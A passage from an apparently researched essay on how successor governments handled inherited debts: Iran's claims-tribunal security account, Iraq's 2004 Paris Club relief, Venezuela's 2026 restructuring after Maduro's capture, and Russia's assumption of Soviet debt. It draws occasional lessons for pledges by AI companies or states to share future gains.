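The simplest explanation for Iran's payments is that its creditors' government already controlled the money. The Tsar's bank balances abroad were tiny compared with his foreign debts, so the Soviets kept far more by refusing to pay than anyone could seize. Iran had more to lose by refusing. The banks received at most about $5.1 billion from the frozen assets, and the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported, citing Iran's official news agency, that $454 million of this later went back to Iran. Subtracting that refund and adding the $2.5 billion in awards gives a total of about $7.1 billion, compared with nearly $10 billion released. Accepting the settlement would therefore have been the better choice even for a government that cared nothing about its reputation.

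Nobody knew in 1981 how much the tribunal would award, but Iran had other reasons to settle. Iraq had invaded in September 1980, and Iran needed cash for the war. Ronald Reagan was about to become president and might have withdrawn Carter's offer. The accords also ended hundreds of American lawsuits. In return, Iran could offer the release of 52 hostages, leverage that a debtor normally lacks with bondholders. Without the hostages, the United States might have kept more of the frozen money for its own claimants.

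The frozen money is only part of the explanation. Awards came to more than twice the security account's initial $1 billion, and Iran refilled the account for many years. The tribunal let Iran use interest on the account to cover part of the refills. In late 1990 President George H. W. Bush also eased a ban on Iranian oil so that Iran could replenish the account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Rush for Iran's Oil After Import Ban Lifted* (1990). Iranian oil could enter the United States only if the proceeds went to settle claims.

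Behzad Nabavi, Iran's chief negotiator in 1981, testified that Iran had offered the account voluntarily, and Iran's lawyers called the offer a gesture to show "how committed the new Islamic regime was to the principle of fulfillment of obligations". An American negotiator testified that the United States had asked for security. An Iranian message of December 1980 gives Nabavi's testimony some support because it proposed a guarantee of $1 billion that would never fall below $500 million. But Iran sent the message while bargaining for the return of billions of dollars, so it is weak evidence that Iran acted on principle.

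Iran also had its own claims to protect, and it gained a forum where it could sue the United States. The Soviets, by contrast, had refused to submit their claim over the Allied intervention to arbitration. Some of Iran's largest claims concerned the Shah's arms purchases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2017), the U.S. government paid $278 million in 1991 for Iranian weapons that were in the United States for repair when the Shah fell.

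In January 2016, the day after the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect, the United States agreed to return $400 million from a trust fund for the Shah's arms orders. It also agreed to pay $1.3 billion in interest, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). Critics called the payment a ransom because Iran released American prisoners at almost the same time. Together with the $454 million returned in 1987, these payments came to about $2.4 billion, more than a third of which was Iran's own money. The total was nearly as much as Americans had won from Iran.

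### Iran stops refilling the account

On 5 November 1992, the security account's balance fell to $253.6 million after some large awards. Iran did not restore it to $500 million, and the United States brought a case the following year. Iran argued that the account already held enough. It said that only two private claims were still pending by the 1999 hearing, worth no more than $62 million before interest. It also blamed low oil prices, its war with Iraq, and hostile American conduct, including attacks on its oil platforms.

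The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected all these arguments in 2000. It found the text "clear and unambiguous" and held that Iran had been in breach since 1992. Both governments could have foreseen in 1981 that oil prices would move and that the number of claims would shrink, and the war with Iraq had already begun. But the tribunal did not order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply. It also noted Iran's pledge to supply more money if an award required it.

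The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) records that Iran still had not refilled the account when the United States brought a second case. This time the United States asked the tribunal to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran refilled it. Iran replied that the account's purpose was to ensure payment of awards to Americans, and that it had paid every one. Private claimants had less security than before, but apparently had not lost any money.

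So money outside the new government's control proved more dependable than its promise to add more. An AI company or state could put shares or cash in a similar account before anyone knew who would control advanced AI, and the beneficiaries could probably count on those assets. But most of the gains from advanced AI would come later, and a duty to pay in a share of later profits would be more like Iran's duty to replenish the account.

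### The remaining cases

The tribunal still exists, although it has resolved all the private claims. The largest remaining claims are Iran's, mostly over military equipment that the Shah bought. They are thought to be worth tens of billions of dollars. In February 2026, Smyth wrote in *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* that the tribunal was still deliberating on the biggest case, which it had heard in 2019. In a smaller case in 2020, the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. Smyth thought it unclear whether the United States had complied, but China Daily's *US deposits $43m compensation in Iran's account at Dutch bank* (2023) relayed an Iranian report of a payment that was apparently this award with interest.

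Iran registered a new case in February 2026 over the American bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to The New Region. The case, known as A-34, reportedly relies on a promise in the Algiers Accords that American policy "is and from now on will be" not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. A war with the United States and Israel, much larger than the June 2025 bombing, began on 28 February 2026.

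The American defence will probably resemble the one in an older case over sanctions and alleged covert operations. According to *Case A-34*, an analysis by the London barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, the United States argued that the promise at issue was a general political commitment and created no legal obligation, partly because it set no specific standards. That argument would be harder to make about the security account, because the accords specified an amount and an end date for it. A government that wanted to escape an AI sharing pledge could use the same defence if the pledge only announced a policy of sharing.

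Iran filed that older case in 1996, and it is still pending. Because the tribunal is taking the cases between the two governments in order, Doughty Street Chambers expect no early decision on A-34. The two governments may settle their claims elsewhere. They reached a memorandum in June 2026 that mentioned at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction, and by November Iran was seeking $290 billion in damages, according to CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026).

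## Iraq after 2003 and Venezuela in 2026: inheriting a fallen ruler's debts

American troops overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003, and American special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Both men left oil-rich countries with debts far larger than their economies, and the United States gained control over the oil money in each case. Most of Iraq's creditors gave up about four-fifths of what it owed them. Venezuela had not made its creditors an offer by early December 2026.

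### Why Iraq did not call the debt odious

Iraq owed roughly $125 billion abroad in 2003, several times its annual output. Saddam Hussein had borrowed most of the principal in the 1980s, during his war with Iran. He had paid almost nothing since he invaded Kuwait in 1990, so unpaid interest made up much of the total. The Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that negotiate jointly with debtors, held $38.9 billion. Banks and suppliers held about $20 billion. Most of the rest was money that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Gulf states had provided for the war with Iran.

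Few debts have fitted the doctrine of odious debt better than Saddam Hussein's. He was a despot who spent heavily on weapons and palaces, and some of his lenders had also sold him the weapons. Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, made this argument to a Senate committee in April 2003. John Snow, the treasury secretary, said that Iraqis should not have to bear the debts of a dictator who was gone.

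Yet the new Iraqi government never asked a court or an arbitrator to apply the doctrine of odious debt. Its lawyers included Lee Buchheit, lead author of *The Dilemma of Odious Debts*, who knew how weak the precedents were. Iraq would have had to go through thousands of claims one at a time, and some of the loans had paid for roads, dams and hospitals. To match the relief it eventually got from the Paris Club, it would have had to prove that four-fifths of the debt by value was odious.

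American officials also had reasons to drop the argument. The United States had supported Saddam against Iran, and other countries with former dictators could have cited Iraq as a precedent for refusing to repay loans from the United States and its allies. Iraq wanted new loans and a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and both would have been harder to get while it was disowning old debts.

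Above all, creditors were willing to give up most of the money without a ruling. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, toured their capitals from December 2003 and came back with promises of substantial relief. In *Rubio y Bessent ante la deuda venezolana*, García-Contreras (2026) argues that the part of the precedent that matters for Venezuela is that Iraq got its creditors to accept losses without declaring Saddam's debt illegitimate. Pénet thinks the odious debt argument still helped Iraq in the negotiations. Lenders that had armed Saddam had reason to avoid public scrutiny of their loans.

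### The shield over Iraq's oil revenue

Iraq could bargain calmly because nobody could seize its oil. In May 2003, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1483, which bound every UN member. It directed the proceeds of Iraqi oil exports into a new Development Fund for Iraq and made both the oil and the money immune from seizure.

Ordinary sovereign immunity would have protected Iraq much less. Oil for sale abroad is commercial property, so a bank with a judgment against Iraq could have tried to seize a cargo in a foreign port or the buyer's payment for it. The resolution barred such seizures until the end of 2007, and the Security Council extended the protection until June 2011. A creditor who refused Iraq's terms therefore faced years of waiting with little to seize. The protection did not cover judgments on contracts that Iraq signed after June 2004, so new lenders and suppliers faced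 less risk than earlier ones.

The Security Council made one large exception to the shield, taking 5 percent of Iraq's oil revenue to compensate people, companies and governments for losses from the invasion of Kuwait. These claimants received all $52.4 billion that a UN commission had awarded them, though the last payment came only in 2022. They did far better than Iraq's lenders because the money came out of export revenue before Iraq could spend it. An AI sharing pledge could also require the beneficiaries' share to be deducted at the source, but Iraq complied under an order that the major powers supported. The beneficiaries of an AI pledge might have no such support, particularly if one of those powers had made the pledge.

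### Eighty percent, in stages

The United States wanted the Paris Club to cancel up to 95 percent of Iraq's debt, while France, Germany and Russia favoured about half. In November 2004 they agreed to cancel 80 percent in three stages. Creditors cancelled 30 percent of the original debt straight away. They cancelled another 30 percent when the IMF approved a full lending programme in December 2005, and the last 20 percent in December 2008, when Iraq had completed three years under such programmes.

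Reducing the debt in stages gave Iraq a reason to keep to the IMF's conditions. The debt fell to 70% of the original amount after the first stage, 40% after the second and 20% after the third. If Iraq had abandoned the programme in 2007, it would have had to repay twice as much as it did by completing it. The $38.9 billion fell to $7.8 billion, which Iraq could repay over 23 years. The United States cancelled all of the $4.1 billion that Iraq owed it.

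Some members of Iraq's interim assembly denounced the agreement because it accepted Saddam's debts as valid. If Iraq had successfully contested their validity, it would have owed nothing on the odious loans but the full amount of the others.

The agreement also required Iraq to seek comparable terms from its other creditors, so that the debt relief from governments would not be used to pay banks in full. In 2005 Iraq offered creditors with small claims 10.25 cents in cash for each dollar owed. Those with larger claims, generally above $35 million, could exchange each $100 of debt for $20 of new bonds that paid 5.8 percent a year and matured in 2028. At a 9 percent yield, the bonds would have been worth about 70 percent of par, or about $14 for each $100 of the original claim. Nearly all the commercial creditors accepted.

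Iraq maintained that much of the wartime money it received from the Gulf states had been a gift. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait neither collected the money nor formally cancelled all of their claims, while the United Arab Emirates cancelled its claims in 2008. China later matched the Paris Club's 80 percent debt reduction.

### Maduro's vice-president takes over

Venezuela's regime has changed less than Iraq's did. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice-president since 2018, became acting president after his capture, and the United States has since recognized her, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela set to disclose $240bn debt burden* (2026). Her ministers and most of the legislators belong to the movement that Hugo Chávez brought to power in 1999. The opposition, led by the Nobel peace laureate María Corina Machado, has not entered government, and Venezuelans have not yet voted on who should replace Maduro.

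Under the continuity rule, none of this affects what Venezuela owes, since the state would be bound even if Machado had taken over the next day. But it limits what the government can credibly say about the debt. Iraq's new leaders could blame Saddam for all of Iraq's debt. Rodríguez was Maduro's finance minister for several years, so calling his regime despotic would condemn her own record. Her government instead blames the default on the financial sanctions the United States imposed from 2017.

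Rodríguez also depends on the country that removed her predecessor. Washington effectively controls the main sources of Venezuela's oil revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Inside the power struggle over Venezuela's debt restructuring*. In January 2026 President Donald Trump issued an order barring creditors from seizing Venezuelan oil revenue held in US Treasury accounts. The order resembles the protection for Iraq's oil, but it is the decision of one government, and a later president could withdraw it.

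Venezuela's restructuring began on 13 May 2026, when the government promised to free the country "from the burden of accumulated debt" (MercoPress, 2026). The government needed US permission even to prepare for talks. A licence issued that month let it hire advisers but not agree a settlement, and excluded Chinese and Russian entities from the process, according to CiberCuba's *Venezuela announces restructuring of external public debt and PDVSA* (2026). The government then hired the investment bank Centerview Partners and the law firm Hogan Lovells.

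### What Venezuela owes

In May, analysts estimated Venezuela's debt at $150 billion to $170 billion. By June the government was preparing to disclose almost $240 billion, and on 24 November it published a total of $237.5 billion for the end of 2025, or 242 percent of annual output. The table uses the breakdown in Diaz (2026), *Ejecutivo confirma deuda pública en 237.500 millones de dólares*. PDVSA is the state oil company.

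| Type of debt | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Bonds sold to foreign investors: principal | 64.2 |
| Bonds sold to foreign investors: unpaid interest | 45.9 |
| Other commercial debt | 6.4 |
| PDVSA's unpaid bills, notes and other non-financial debt | 67.3 |
| Arbitration awards and lawsuits | 26.3 |
| Loans from other governments | 23.3 |
| Loans from development banks and similar lenders | 4.2 |
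| Total | 237.5 (the parts add up to 237.6 because of rounding) |

The total probably overstates what Venezuela owes to outsiders. PDVSA owes about $35 billion on promissory notes to state bodies such as the central bank, according to Maracara (2026), in *Siete claves para entender la deuda de $237.544 millones*. These notes make up more than half of PDVSA's non-financial debt, and it owes the other $32.2 billion to suppliers and business partners. Without the notes, the national total falls to about $202 billion.

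Rocha (2026), in *Venezuela outlines debt load ahead of restructuring*, also reports that analysts think the total looks exaggerated. A government that wants a large haircut has an incentive to report a large debt. But the campaign group Transparencia Venezuela says the list leaves out debts of other big state companies. Public Debt Is Public's *Green Light, Red Tape* points out that negotiators still don't know exactly who holds which claims, on what terms and with what priority.

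Estimates of Venezuela's debt to China range from $10–15 billion (S&P Global, 2026) to roughly $20 billion (Atlantic Council). NeoFeed puts the debt to Russia at about $6 billion. If NeoFeed's figure is right, the official total for government loans leaves at most $17 billion for China.

Venezuela repaid the Chinese loans with oil, which protected China as long as the oil kept flowing, but shipments fell to zero after the American intervention. Ji (2026), in *In Venezuela, China's oil-for-loan deals run into huge US-led debt restructuring*, describes the risk of a stand-off between Beijing and Washington. China could refuse the restructuring terms, demand the same treatment as bondholders, or obstruct debt relief for other countries where it is also a major lender. A promise to share an AI system's future gains would have the same weakness as the Chinese loans if someone else took control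 of the system.

Owners of expropriated businesses hold many of the arbitration awards. Chávez's government took over the oil projects of ConocoPhillips, an American company, in 2007, and a World Bank tribunal awarded the company $8.7 billion in 2019. Before later interest, that is about a third of the table's total for awards and lawsuits. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, lost its rights to a Venezuelan gold deposit in 2011 and won $1.2 billion plus interest in 2016.

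Crystallex tried to seize PDVSA's shares in an American holding company that owns Citgo, a refiner with three large plants in the United States. In 2018 a Delaware judge allowed it to pursue them because Venezuela had controlled PDVSA so closely that the two were legally indistinguishable. Other creditors, including ConocoPhillips, joined the case with claims totalling about $19 billion. In November 2025 the same judge approved a sale of the shares to an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott, for a bid worth about $5.9 billion, subject to a US Treasury licence. Even a successful sale would leave most of the creditors in the case unpaid, and they would have to seek payment in the restructuring.

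### What the bond prices mean

In 2020 Venezuela's bonds due in 2027 traded at 6.25 cents on the dollar. After Maduro's capture they rose to about 40 cents, according to the Atlantic Council, and some other Venezuelan bonds came close to 50. The 2027 bonds later passed 50 cents, then fell below that price in June 2026 for the first time since 10 April, according to Diario Primicia's *Bonos de Venezuela caen a su nivel más bajo en dos meses* (2026).

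The capture explains only part of the rise from 6 to 40 cents. American sanctions barred US investors from buying the bonds between 2019 and 2023, which pushed prices far below what a settlement might have been worth. Prices recovered after the US government lifted the ban and were around 30 cents before the raid, partly because investors expected Maduro to fall. The Tsar's bonds, by contrast, still traded at 55 percent of par the day after the Soviets repudiated them.

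Bond prices are quoted as a share of face value, but a buyer also acquires the right to eight years or more of unpaid interest. Across all the bonds in the official total, Venezuela owes about $1.71 for every dollar of face value. A price of 40 cents is therefore about 23 percent of the full claim, and does not mean that investors expect to recover 40 percent of what Venezuela owes them.

Today's price also differs from the expected payment. Suppose investors think a settlement will take two years and want a return of 12 percent a year for waiting and the risk. They will pay 40 now if they expect to receive something worth about 50, or 29 percent of the current claim, at settlement. If they see a one in five chance of getting nothing, the payment in the other cases must be worth about 63.

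Researchers at the bank Citi expected recoveries in the mid-forties, or the high forties if creditors also received securities linked to oil income. An investor who bought at 5 cents and recovered 45 would get back nine times the original stake. The fund manager VanEck's *Venezuela* (2026) estimates that creditors would need to accept a haircut of 54 percent under the incumbent government but 26 percent under an opposition one. The two forecasts for the incumbent are closer than they look, because a 54 percent cut to a claim of 171 would leave new bonds with a face value of 79, which could easily trade well under par.

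VanEck's estimates depend almost entirely on elections and oil production. It counts $174 billion of claims that would rank equally in a restructuring, so the difference between the two haircuts is worth about $49 billion to creditors. They would apparently gain from a more complete change of regime, as long as the new rulers did not dispute the debt itself. VanEck manages funds for investors in emerging markets, which may influence its view. It also assumes that creditors will not exchange their bonds until 2028.

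### The 2020 bonds and the legislature that rejected them

Venezuela has already fought one long case over whether a debt was valid. In October 2016 PDVSA was short of cash and persuaded investors to exchange $2.8 billion of bonds due in 2017 for $3.4 billion of new ones due in 2020. It pledged 50.1 percent of the shares in Citgo's immediate parent company as security.

The opposition had won control of the National Assembly in December 2015. Venezuela's constitution requires the assembly to approve contracts in the national public interest with foreign companies. In September 2016 the assembly passed a resolution rejecting the pledge of the Citgo shares, but PDVSA pledged them anyway because Maduro's government and the Supreme Court had stopped treating the assembly's decisions as binding.

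The dispute reached the courts because the United States changed whom it recognized as Venezuela's president. In January 2019 it recognized Juan Guaidó, the assembly's leader, although Maduro still governed the country. Guaidó's appointees took control of PDVSA's interests in the United States. In October 2019 they missed a $913 million bond payment, the assembly declared the bonds void, and PDVSA asked a federal court in New York to do the same. Maduro's opponents were therefore trying to cancel a debt incurred under Maduro, in the name of the company that had borrowed the money.

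Under the bond contracts, New York law applied, and in 2020 Judge Katherine Polk Failla upheld the bonds on that basis. But in 2024 New York's highest court ruled that Venezuelan law governed whether PDVSA had validly issued the bonds, while New York law applied to everything else about the contracts. The case then returned to Failla, who had to decide what Venezuela's constitution required in 2016.

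On 18 September 2025 she again upheld the bonds and the pledge. She concluded that Venezuelan law did not require the assembly to approve the bonds when PDVSA issued them, and that the assembly's later declaration could not undo a valid contract.

The ruling mattered to everyone pursuing Citgo. The 2020 bondholders' security is closer to the refineries in the chain of ownership than the shares that Crystallex attached, so a buyer of those shares could lose Citgo to the bondholders unless it paid them. The Elliott affiliate set aside about $2.1 billion, separate from its bid, to settle with them. If Failla had struck down the bonds, a buyer could have offered that money to the other creditors.

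Taft rejected the oil concession in the Tinoco case because the legislature had not approved it as the law required. In the PDVSA case, the court applied the same test and reached the opposite result. This means that even if an AI sharing pledge chose New York or English law, a court might still look to the home country's law to decide whether a state-owned AI company had the power to give away its future income.

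### The whole debt or only part of it?

Buchheit takes the orthodox view that any government that succeeds Maduro inherits the whole debt, whatever Maduro did with the money. That government can still ask for relief on the grounds that it cannot pay, or contest a particular contract for bribery or lack of authority.

In May 2017 an arm of Goldman Sachs paid about $865 million for PDVSA bonds with a face value of $2.8 billion, which the central bank had been holding. Critics called them "hunger bonds" because the cash went to Maduro while Venezuelans were short of food. Julio Borges, then president of the National Assembly, said he would urge a future democratic government not to honour them. The purchase comes close to meeting all the conditions for odious debt, although PDVSA had issued the bonds three years earlier.

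In 2026 both sides of Venezuelan politics called for a review of the debt. On 1 December Rodríguez told parliament that she would not accept commercial debt "caused by corruption", because Venezuelans were not going to pay for it, according to Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026). Her government had hired auditors three months earlier. *Delcy Rodríguez descarta pagar pasivos por corrupción* (Prado, 2026) reports that the firm is Kroll and that it is concentrating on PDVSA's unpaid bills.

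This position is closer to Buchheit's than it sounds, since he accepts bribery as a defence. It would also save little. If the auditors rejected a fifth of the $32.2 billion that PDVSA owes to suppliers and partners, that would remove about $6.4 billion, or less than 3 percent of the national total. A 54 percent haircut on the bonds alone would remove $59 billion and would not require proof of a crime.

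Machado's team would examine the bonds as well. Gustavo García, an economist who advises her, said on 30 November that her government would conduct a financial and legal audit of the foreign debt to determine whether there was a legitimate basis for issuing it. The bond most open to challenge is probably the $5 billion one that Maduro's government issued in December 2016 without the opposition assembly's approval. The ruling for the PDVSA bondholders does not necessarily protect it, because the borrower was the state itself. Most of the older bonds date from years when Chávez's supporters controlled the assembly, so challenging them for lack of approval would be much harder.

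García also argued that a government without "original legitimacy" cannot restructure the debt. The Tinoco award contradicts him, because Taft required only control of the country, and Rodríguez has both control and American recognition. But creditors still have reason to worry, because if she signs a settlement and then loses an election, her successors will inherit the new bonds and may want to reopen the settlement.

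### The talks in late 2026

Rodríguez said in her December speech that she wanted an "amicable" agreement, and that Venezuela did not need to auction off its assets. She expected that starting a restructuring would let Venezuela borrow $10 billion to $17 billion from other governments and international lenders, which she would spend on wages, infrastructure and public services. Venezuela needs the money more urgently than it did in May, because two earthquakes on 24 June left a reconstruction bill of around $37 billion.

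Venezuela's government proposes a single restructuring of its own debts and PDVSA's but has not said how much relief it wants, according to EconoTimes' *Venezuela Plans Debt Restructuring as Burden Reaches $237.5 Billion* (2026). Iraq's negotiators could rely on an IMF assessment of what the country could afford. The IMF resumed contact with Venezuela in April 2026, after a seven-year break, but is not taking part in the restructuring. On 30 November, thirty Venezuelan economists questioned the technical, accounting and legal basis of the government's plan and pointed out that its introduction disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the figures.

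The bondholders are better organized. La República's *El bloque de acreedores de Venezuela crece hasta alcanzar los US$22.000 millones* (2026) reported that by October their main group, whose members include Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and Morgan Stanley, held $22 billion of bonds. Confirmado's *Bloomberg* (2026) puts this at about 40 percent of the outstanding debt, which can only refer to the bonds' face value. Many of the state's bonds require consent from holders of at least 75 percent of an issue before Venezuela can change the payment terms for everyone, so a group with 40 percent of such an issue can block a deal.

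Iraq's creditors were mainly governments, which could write off loans for diplomatic reasons. Governments hold only about a tenth of Venezuela's debt, and China, the largest creditor among them, has no wish to help an American project. Private funds hold most of the bonds and will want as much as they can get. An 80 percent haircut is therefore unlikely, and a quick settlement will be difficult.

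Rodríguez had hoped to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Rachel Ziemba, an adviser at the consultancy Horizon Engage, expected talks to continue well into 2027, according to S&P Global's *Venezuela debt restructuring may take years* (2026). Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said restructurings of similar scale have taken about 30 months on average. Counting from May 2026, that would mean a settlement in November 2028.

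## The Soviet Union's breakup: Russia takes the debts and the assets

Fifteen states replaced the Soviet Union in 1991, and its creditors did not know which of them owed the money. Creditors of Iraq and Venezuela did not have this problem, because those countries remained the same states after their rulers fell. Only Russia ended up paying the Soviet debts.

Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union borrowed cautiously, and Western banks considered it an excellent credit risk. It then borrowed heavily to import food, consumer goods and machinery. Sergey Storchak, who was Russia's deputy finance minister, writes in *Russia's Role in Evolution of Paris Club* that Soviet foreign debt tripled from $31 billion in 1985 to almost $97 billion in 1991. Other estimates were lower. In October 1991 a Soviet deputy foreign minister put the debt at about $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet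 Republics OK Plan to Pay Off Debts* (1991).

By then the country was running out of money. *Former Soviet Union* (1995), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, records that Soviet currency reserves fell from $14.6 billion at the end of 1989 to about $5.1 billion two years later. An adviser to the Soviet president disclosed that only 240 tons of gold remained, whereas the CIA had estimated 2,105 tons for 1990. Commercial banks had stopped lending, so Western governments, above all Germany's, had become the main creditors.

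### Every republic liable for the whole debt

The Group of Seven (G7), the leading industrial democracies, would not lend more until the republics promised to honour the existing debt. The republics that signed a memorandum of 28 October 1991 accepted joint and several liability, which made each of them liable to creditors for the whole debt, not just its own share.

Suppose three partners owe a bank 100 and agree among themselves to pay 60, 30 and 10. If each is liable only for its own share, the bank can claim at most 10 from the smallest partner. Under joint and several liability, the bank can claim all 100 from that partner, which must then try to recover 90 from the other two. The partners, not the bank, then bear the risk that one of them cannot pay.

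Uzbekistan mined about a quarter of Soviet gold, so it had an asset creditors could pursue. It refused to be liable for the other republics' shares, arguing that only three or four of them could earn the money to pay, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Individual Soviet Republics Wrangle With West Over Aid*. Its own share later came to $3.2 billion, but signing would have made it liable for the full $97 billion. GAO lists eight republics that accepted this joint liability, while Storchak counts twelve. In return, the G7 agreed in November to defer about $3.6 billion of principal.

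A treaty of 4 December 1991 assigned each republic a fixed percentage of the Soviet Union's debts and the same percentage of its foreign assets. The percentages reflected each republic's economic weight. An earlier Ukrainian proposal had based the shares on population, foreign trade and output. If the three measures counted equally, a republic with 18 percent of the people, 14 percent of the trade and 17 percent of the output would take 16.3 percent.

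The largest foreign asset was about $150 billion in loans and other financial claims, mostly on developing countries. The table applies the treaty's percentages to Storchak's totals.

| Republic | Share (percent) | Debt ($ billion) | Foreign claims at face value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 61.34 | 59.2 | 92.0 |
| Ukraine | 16.37 | 15.8 | 24.6 |
| Belarus | 4.13 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Kazakhstan | 3.86 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
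| Uzbekistan | 3.27 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Seven smaller republics | 7.88 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 3.17 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

### Why only Russia paid

The republics were supposed to send foreign currency to Vnesheconombank, the Soviet foreign trade bank in Moscow, which would pay the creditors. A year later, only Russia had sent any.

The other republics told GAO's investigators why they had not paid their shares of the Soviet debt. Nobody had divided the Soviet assets, and officials in Ukraine and Kazakhstan complained that Vnesheconombank had frozen their companies' foreign currency. Russian officials replied that the Soviet government had already spent the money. Ukraine said it was ready to pay its share but feared that Vnesheconombank would use the money for Russia's debts. Kazakhstan tried to pay Deutsche Bank directly, but the bank refused. Uzbekistan wanted to know how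 the others had calculated its share.

Joint and several liability probably made the signatories less willing to pay, since one that paid its own share in full would still have been liable for everyone else's. Russia could not service the debt alone, and paid only about 10 percent of what fell due in 1992. Overdue payments rose from $4.8 billion to $11.8 billion during the year.

### The zero option

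In November 1991, Russia first offered to pay the entire Soviet foreign debt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Says It's Ready to Pay All of Soviet Foreign Debt* (1991), Russia's deputy finance minister, Andrei Zverev, argued that the other republics would default and the debt "would come back to Russia in the end". Within days, Boris Yeltsin's Russian government issued decrees that in effect nationalized the Soviet gold and currency reserves.

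In 1992 Russia offered the other republics what became known as the zero option. Russia would take over a republic's share of the Soviet debt if the republic gave up its share of Soviet assets abroad.

Belarus, for example, could keep $4.0 billion of debt and $6.2 billion of foreign claims, or give up both to Russia. At face value, it would lose $2.2 billion by accepting Russia's offer. But in 1992 the Soviet Union's debtors paid Russia only $120 million of the roughly $10 billion they owed that year. If the claims were worth 10 cents on the dollar, Belarus's share was worth $0.6 billion, and accepting the offer would leave it $3.4 billion better off. Belarus would gain by keeping its share only if the claims were worth more than about 64 cents on the dollar.

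Belarus might also have hoped to settle its debt at a discount. Soviet loans traded at an average of 26.8 cents on the dollar between July 1992 and March 1994. At that price, buying back its debt would have cost Belarus about $1.1 billion, which was probably still more than its claims were worth.

The claims were worth so little partly because new governments in the borrowing countries did not want to repay their predecessors' loans, many of which had paid for Soviet weapons. About 95 percent of the claims were in Soviet roubles or a special trading currency, and some borrowers tried to repay in the new, nearly worthless Russian rouble. Seventeen of the poorest borrowers owed $15.5 billion, which debt relief eventually reduced to $1.6 billion. Storchak had an interest in making the assets look less valuable, because some countries accused Russia of profiting from the exchange, but the tiny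 payments in 1992 support his account.

Nine republics had signed by the end of 1993, according to GAO. Storchak says twelve had signed by March 1993, but this seems too high. An April 1993 memorandum in the World Bank's *Paris Club* (1993) lists only four that had given up their share of the assets in return for Russia taking their share of the debt: Belarus, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. Four others had let Russia manage their share of the debt.

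These agreements could not release a republic from its promise to the creditors unless the creditors consented. On 2 April 1993, in Paris, Russia declared that it was liable for the Soviet debt and would honour it in full. Nineteen creditor governments replied that they would not seek payment from any republic that had reached such an agreement with Russia. Both texts are in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *債務救済措置に関する日本国政府とロシア連邦政府との間の二の交換公文* (1994), an exchange of notes with Russia on debt relief.

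The creditor governments could have rejected Russia as sole debtor, because they negotiated together and held a signed memorandum. The beneficiaries of an AI sharing pledge might have neither advantage. A company or state could then pass the pledge to a successor too weak to honour it, and nobody would be in a position to object.

### Why other states accepted Russia as the continuator

According to *Collapse*, a history of the Soviet Union's last years, Yeltsin accepted his advisers' plan for economic reform on the condition that the West and the other republics recognize Russia as a great power and the main legal successor to the Soviet Union, with its nuclear arsenal and other global assets.

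The law did not clearly support Russia keeping the Soviet Union's membership of the United Nations. On 21 December 1991, eleven republics signed the *Alma-Ata Declaration* (1991), which stated that the Soviet Union "ceases to exist". If it had dissolved, no state could continue its membership. But on the same day the eleven republics agreed to support Russia keeping the membership, including the permanent seat on the Security Council. Yeltsin informed the UN Secretary-General three days later, and Russia took the seat without a vote.

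Edwin Williamson, the US State Department's legal adviser, said a few months later that one might speak of a lack of international law on treaty succession rather than a body of it (Williamson (1992), in *Treaty Succession and Related Issues*). Governments therefore had considerable freedom to choose the answer that suited them. Andrei Kozyrev, Russia's foreign minister at the time, later recalled that Western governments, especially Britain's, had suggested the idea of a continuator. Otherwise all the successors would have had to hold an international conference to decide who got the Security Council seat.

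The other republics had little to lose at the UN, because Ukraine and Belarus had been members in their own right since 1945 and the rest could apply. Western governments preferred to deal with a single nuclear power that accepted the old treaties. In January 1992 Yeltsin confirmed all the Soviet Union's arms-control obligations, according to *Arms Control Agreements* (1993). By the end of 1996, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had transferred the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory to Russia.

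Taking on the debt also gave Russia access to credit, though less than it had hoped. Western governments and international lenders announced $40 billion of support for 1992 and 1993 but delivered $23 billion. Of that, $18 billion was export credit, much of which Russia had to repay within three years.

Russia obtained debt relief more easily. In Paris in April 1993, Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Shokhin told the creditors that Russia could pay at most $3.5 billion that year. He warned that each additional $1 billion would increase the budget deficit by more than 1 percent of output and endanger Yeltsin's reforms. The creditors postponed about $15 billion of payments, even though Russia had not agreed the IMF programme they normally required. Yeltsin's government acknowledged the Soviet debt at that meeting before it got relief, whereas the Bolsheviks had refused to acknowledge the Tsar's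 debts until they received new loans.

### The Baltic states inherit nothing

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania refused to take on any of the debt, although the republics' treaty had allotted them 3.17 percent. The Soviet Union had annexed all three in 1940, and many Western governments had never recognized the annexation. The Baltic governments therefore argued that they were the same states that had existed before 1940, now free of an occupier, and not successors to the Soviet Union.

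The introduction to the *Declaration by the Heads of State of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine* (1991) records that the UN admitted the Baltic states on 17 September 1991, more than three months before the Soviet Union ended. They signed neither the October memorandum nor the December treaty.

Continuity normally means that a state keeps its debts, but the Baltic states claimed to be the same states that had existed before the war to reject debts the Soviet Union had incurred. They also gave up any claim under the treaty to a share of Soviet assets. Russia took on their shares of the debt along with the rest, so the creditors had no need to test the Baltic states' argument.

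### Ukraine keeps its claim

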